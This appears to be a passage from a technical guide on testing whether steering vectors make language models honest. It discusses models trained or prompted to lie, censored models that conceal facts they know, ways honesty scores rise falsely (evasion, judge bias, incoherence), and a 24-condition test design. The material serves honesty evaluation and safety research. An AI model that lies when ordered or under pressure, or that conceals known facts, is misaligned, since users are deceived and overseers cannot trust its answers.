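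Cooney and colleagues used the 13 models to test lie detectors, not steering. One of their probes reads a model's activations when it answers "did you lie?". The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.85 on models prompted to hide the user's gender, but its median across the 13 trained models was 0.65. Steering may show a similar drop, so a developer worried about trained lying should test on trained models like these as well as on prompted lies.

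### Models that censor facts they know

Some publicly available models conceal facts without experimenters making them do so. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied such models from Chinese developers. They wrote 90 test questions on 12 censored subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and assembled over 1,500 reference facts. A judge model gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 and recorded which facts the answer stated or contradicted.

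The evidence that models know the reference facts comes from their own answers. Over ten answers to each question, an unmodified Qwen3-32B stated 69% of these facts more often than it contradicted them. If a model never states a fact, it remains uncertain whether the model knows it.

The researchers made a steering vector from true statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. They chose its layer and strength on ten separate questions. In the table, an answer contains a falsehood if it contradicts at least one reference fact.

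| Method | Qwen3-32B honesty score | Answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B honesty score | Answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Honesty prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |

On Qwen3-32B, steering did better than both the honesty prompt and honesty fine-tuning, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found on Claude models. About a quarter of the steered model's answers still contained a falsehood.

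Steering raised the smaller model's honesty score but did not reduce the number of answers containing a falsehood. The score also rewards completeness, and the steered model refused less often (9.7% of answers, down from 17.6%) and stated more of the facts (23.0%, up from 14.1%), but also more falsehoods. Among answers that were not refusals, the share containing a falsehood fell only from about 55% to 51%, which could be due to chance.

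Casademunt and colleagues also tried a vector made from the single confession-and-denial pair that Wang and colleagues had used. On the ten tuning questions, it improved the honesty score about as much as the other vector but didn't reduce falsehoods, so a developer who looked only at the score could not have told the two vectors apart.

### Gains that are not honesty

The table lists six ways in which a score can rise without the model becoming more honest, and a control for each.

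| False gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Shorter or more evasive answers | Record answer length, and count honest answers, evasions and lies separately |
| Incoherent text | Score coherence separately and measure repetition |
| Refusal to play a legitimate role | Ask for harmless fiction with and without steering |
| A judge's bias | Add a second measure that doesn't rely on the same judge |
| General disruption of the model | Steer with random vectors of the same size |
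| Trained lying that wears off with any further training | Fine-tune on unrelated data |

A change in answer length can look like a gain in honesty. Shorter, vaguer answers do well on tests such as MASK, whose main score doesn't count evasions as lies, and longer answers do well on tests that count disclosed facts. In Casademunt and colleagues' study, one of the best methods, which had the model continue a plain-text transcript instead of answering in a chat, produced much longer text. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of such a gain remains without the difference in length.

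For coherence, Herbster and colleagues supplemented the judge's score with cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model when it has the honest prompt:

H = −(1/T) Σ ln p(tokenₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the unsteered model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Garbled text has a high H. But repetitive text is easy to predict and can have a low H, so the developer needs to measure repetition as well.

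Wang and colleagues mention that making a model honest could also make it refuse harmless role-play. A character in a story can lie without the model lying, because the model isn't presenting the character's words as its own. To check for this side effect, the developer could ask the model to write a dishonest witness, bluff in a card game or argue an assigned side in a debate, then count how often it refuses or interrupts the role. These requests belong in a separate test, because in the honesty test a refusal to play a role could be mistaken for a refusal to deceive.

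A judge can create a false gain when its error rate differs between steered and unsteered answers. Suppose the model is honest half the time with or without steering, and the judge labels every honest answer correctly. Suppose the judge also mislabels 10% of dishonest answers as honest without steering but 30% with steering, perhaps because the steered ones sound apologetic. Measured honesty then rises from 55% to 65%, entirely because of the judge's errors.

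Herbster and colleagues checked their choice of layers and strengths in three other ways. They had the judge choose the better of two answers, measured how similar the steered answers were in meaning to honest ones, and calculated cross-entropy. All three supported their choice. But the pairwise comparison used the same judge and could share its biases, and an answer can resemble an honest one while getting the crucial figure wrong. For scenarios with a definite fact to disclose, such as an error rate, a program can check whether the figure appears. People who don't know which answers came from a steered model should also grade a sample from every condition.

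Steering with random vectors shows how much of a gain comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Several vectors are needed because their effects vary, as they did across Luikham's six. With gated steering, the control should shift activations at the same tokens by the same distance in a random direction, so that the two conditions differ only in direction.

Training on unrelated data tests whether a model would have stopped lying after any further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on code, ordinary instructions and web text, and honesty fine-tuning had a clearly larger effect than any of these. This control matters most when the honesty method involves training, as with adapters.

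The choice of unrelated data affects the result. Casademunt and colleagues got a gain from training on the ordinary Alpaca data, but it disappeared when they used answers to the same instructions rewritten by DeepSeek, another Chinese model. The original answers may therefore have taught the models to discuss censored subjects more freely. A developer should try at least two unrelated datasets before concluding that training in general restores honesty.

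An auditor may still welcome a gain from disruption if it reveals a hidden fact. But it is a poor basis for relying on the vector, because there is little reason to expect the same disruption to stop a different lie.

### A full test in 24 cells

The main test can compare four conditions: no steering, the honesty vector, a random vector and an honesty prompt. The developer runs each condition with three kinds of prompt, on one checkpoint from before fine-tuning and one from after. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. With 112 scenarios in each, the number Herbster and colleagues used, the test needs 2,688 responses.

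The three prompts should differ only in what pushes the model to lie. In a scenario about a missed security flaw, the neutral version would state the flaw and let the user ask about it. The pressure prompt would add that the client may cancel its contract, and the order to lie would tell the model to deflect. The developer should also vary the wording of the order, so that the vector can't work just by cancelling one familiar sentence. Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lying with 64 prompts that encourage it, half of which told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

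The developer must choose the vector, layer and strength on scenarios outside the test set, then keep them fixed. The developer should put similar effort into choosing the honesty prompt. Casademunt and colleagues tried five honesty prompts on their tuning questions, and a different one worked best for each model. The random condition could use seven vectors with 16 scenarios each, which would keep the total at 112 responses.

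If the operator adds the vector at run time, one fine-tuned model serves all four conditions. An embedded edit requires more work, because the developer has to write the honesty vector and the random vectors into separate copies of the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune every copy the same way. An unedited copy fine-tuned the same way can serve for both the unsteered and honesty-prompt conditions.

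Comparing the honesty vector with random vectors when the model is ordered to lie shows whether the vector's direction matters. Comparing it with the honesty prompt shows whether steering improves on prompting enough to justify the extra work. The unsteered model's results before and after fine-tuning show the effect of fine-tuning alone, which the developer needs to know before calculating how much of the steering gain survived.

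Each cell has a margin of error. At an honesty rate p with n scenarios, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 112, the margin is 0.074, so the range around a measured 80% is roughly 73% to 87%. Halving the margin would take four times as many scenarios, or 10,752 responses in all. Herbster and colleagues' scenarios cover eight categories, with an average of 14 scenarios per category in each cell. With only 14 scenarios, the margin is about 21 points, so only large differences between categories would be visible.

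Using the same scenarios in every cell makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the model is honest in 90 of the 112 scenarios with the vector and in 79 with the honesty prompt, a difference of 9.8 points. If the two cells used unrelated scenarios, the margin of error on this difference would be 11.2 points, and the result could be due to chance. If they share scenarios, and the model is honest with only the vector in 17 of them and with only the prompt in 6, the margin is 8.2 points, so the evidence favours the vector.

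### The lowest cell and the mean

Averaging the cells can hide the failure that the test was meant to find. The table gives invented honesty rates for two vectors.

| Prompt and checkpoint | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, before fine-tuning | 97% | 90% |
| Pressure, before | 88% | 82% |
| Order to lie, before | 80% | 74% |
| Neutral, after fine-tuning | 96% | 88% |
| Pressure, after | 84% | 78% |
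| Order to lie, after | 35% | 68% |
| Mean | 80% | 80% |

Vector A does better than vector B in five of the six cells, but with A, the fine-tuned model lies in most scenarios when ordered to lie. Anyone who can prompt the fine-tuned model can give that order every time. The mean across the six cells doesn't help an operator choose between the vectors. An operator who expects hostile prompts should prefer B, while one who controls every prompt and never fine-tunes the model might reasonably choose A.

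The lowest of several measurements also tends to be low partly by chance. If the true honesty rate were 80% in all six cells, the lowest measured rate would still average about 75%. Vector A's 35% is far too low to be explained by chance, but a cell with the lowest measured rate, at 74%, might be no worse than the rest. Rerunning that cell on new scenarios would show whether it is.

Even the lowest cell is an average over 112 scenarios. Running each scenario ten times, for a total of 1,120 responses, would show whether a few nearly always produce lies.

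### When to test again

Every fine-tune needs a new test, because Glass and colleagues found that behaviour can return even while the steering edit is still in the weights. The developer can keep the results from the old checkpoint and run only the 12 cells for the new one, which takes 1,344 responses. After a minor update, it may be enough to run the pressure prompts and the orders to lie, each with and without the honesty vector, which takes four cells and 448 responses. A fall larger than the margin of error would justify running the other eight cells.

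The developer should also repeat the check on beliefs after fine-tuning, which can teach a model new facts or falsehoods. A wrong answer that was a lie on the old checkpoint may be a sincere mistake on the new one. Dropping every scenario that the new model gets wrong under the neutral prompt would be risky, because the training may have taught it to lie even without pressure. The developer should report how many scenarios fail this check and look for the missing knowledge in other tasks, as Cooney and colleagues did.

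Some changes require a new test even if the model hasn't been fine-tuned. Storing the weights at lower precision can shift the activations, and a new standard system prompt can counteract the vector in ways the old one didn't. When someone discovers a new wording that makes the steered model lie, the developer should add it to the set of orders straight away. If only the judge changes, the developer can rescore the saved answers instead of generating new ones.

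Once a developer has adjusted the vector several times based on results from the same 112 scenarios, those scenarios have become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones.
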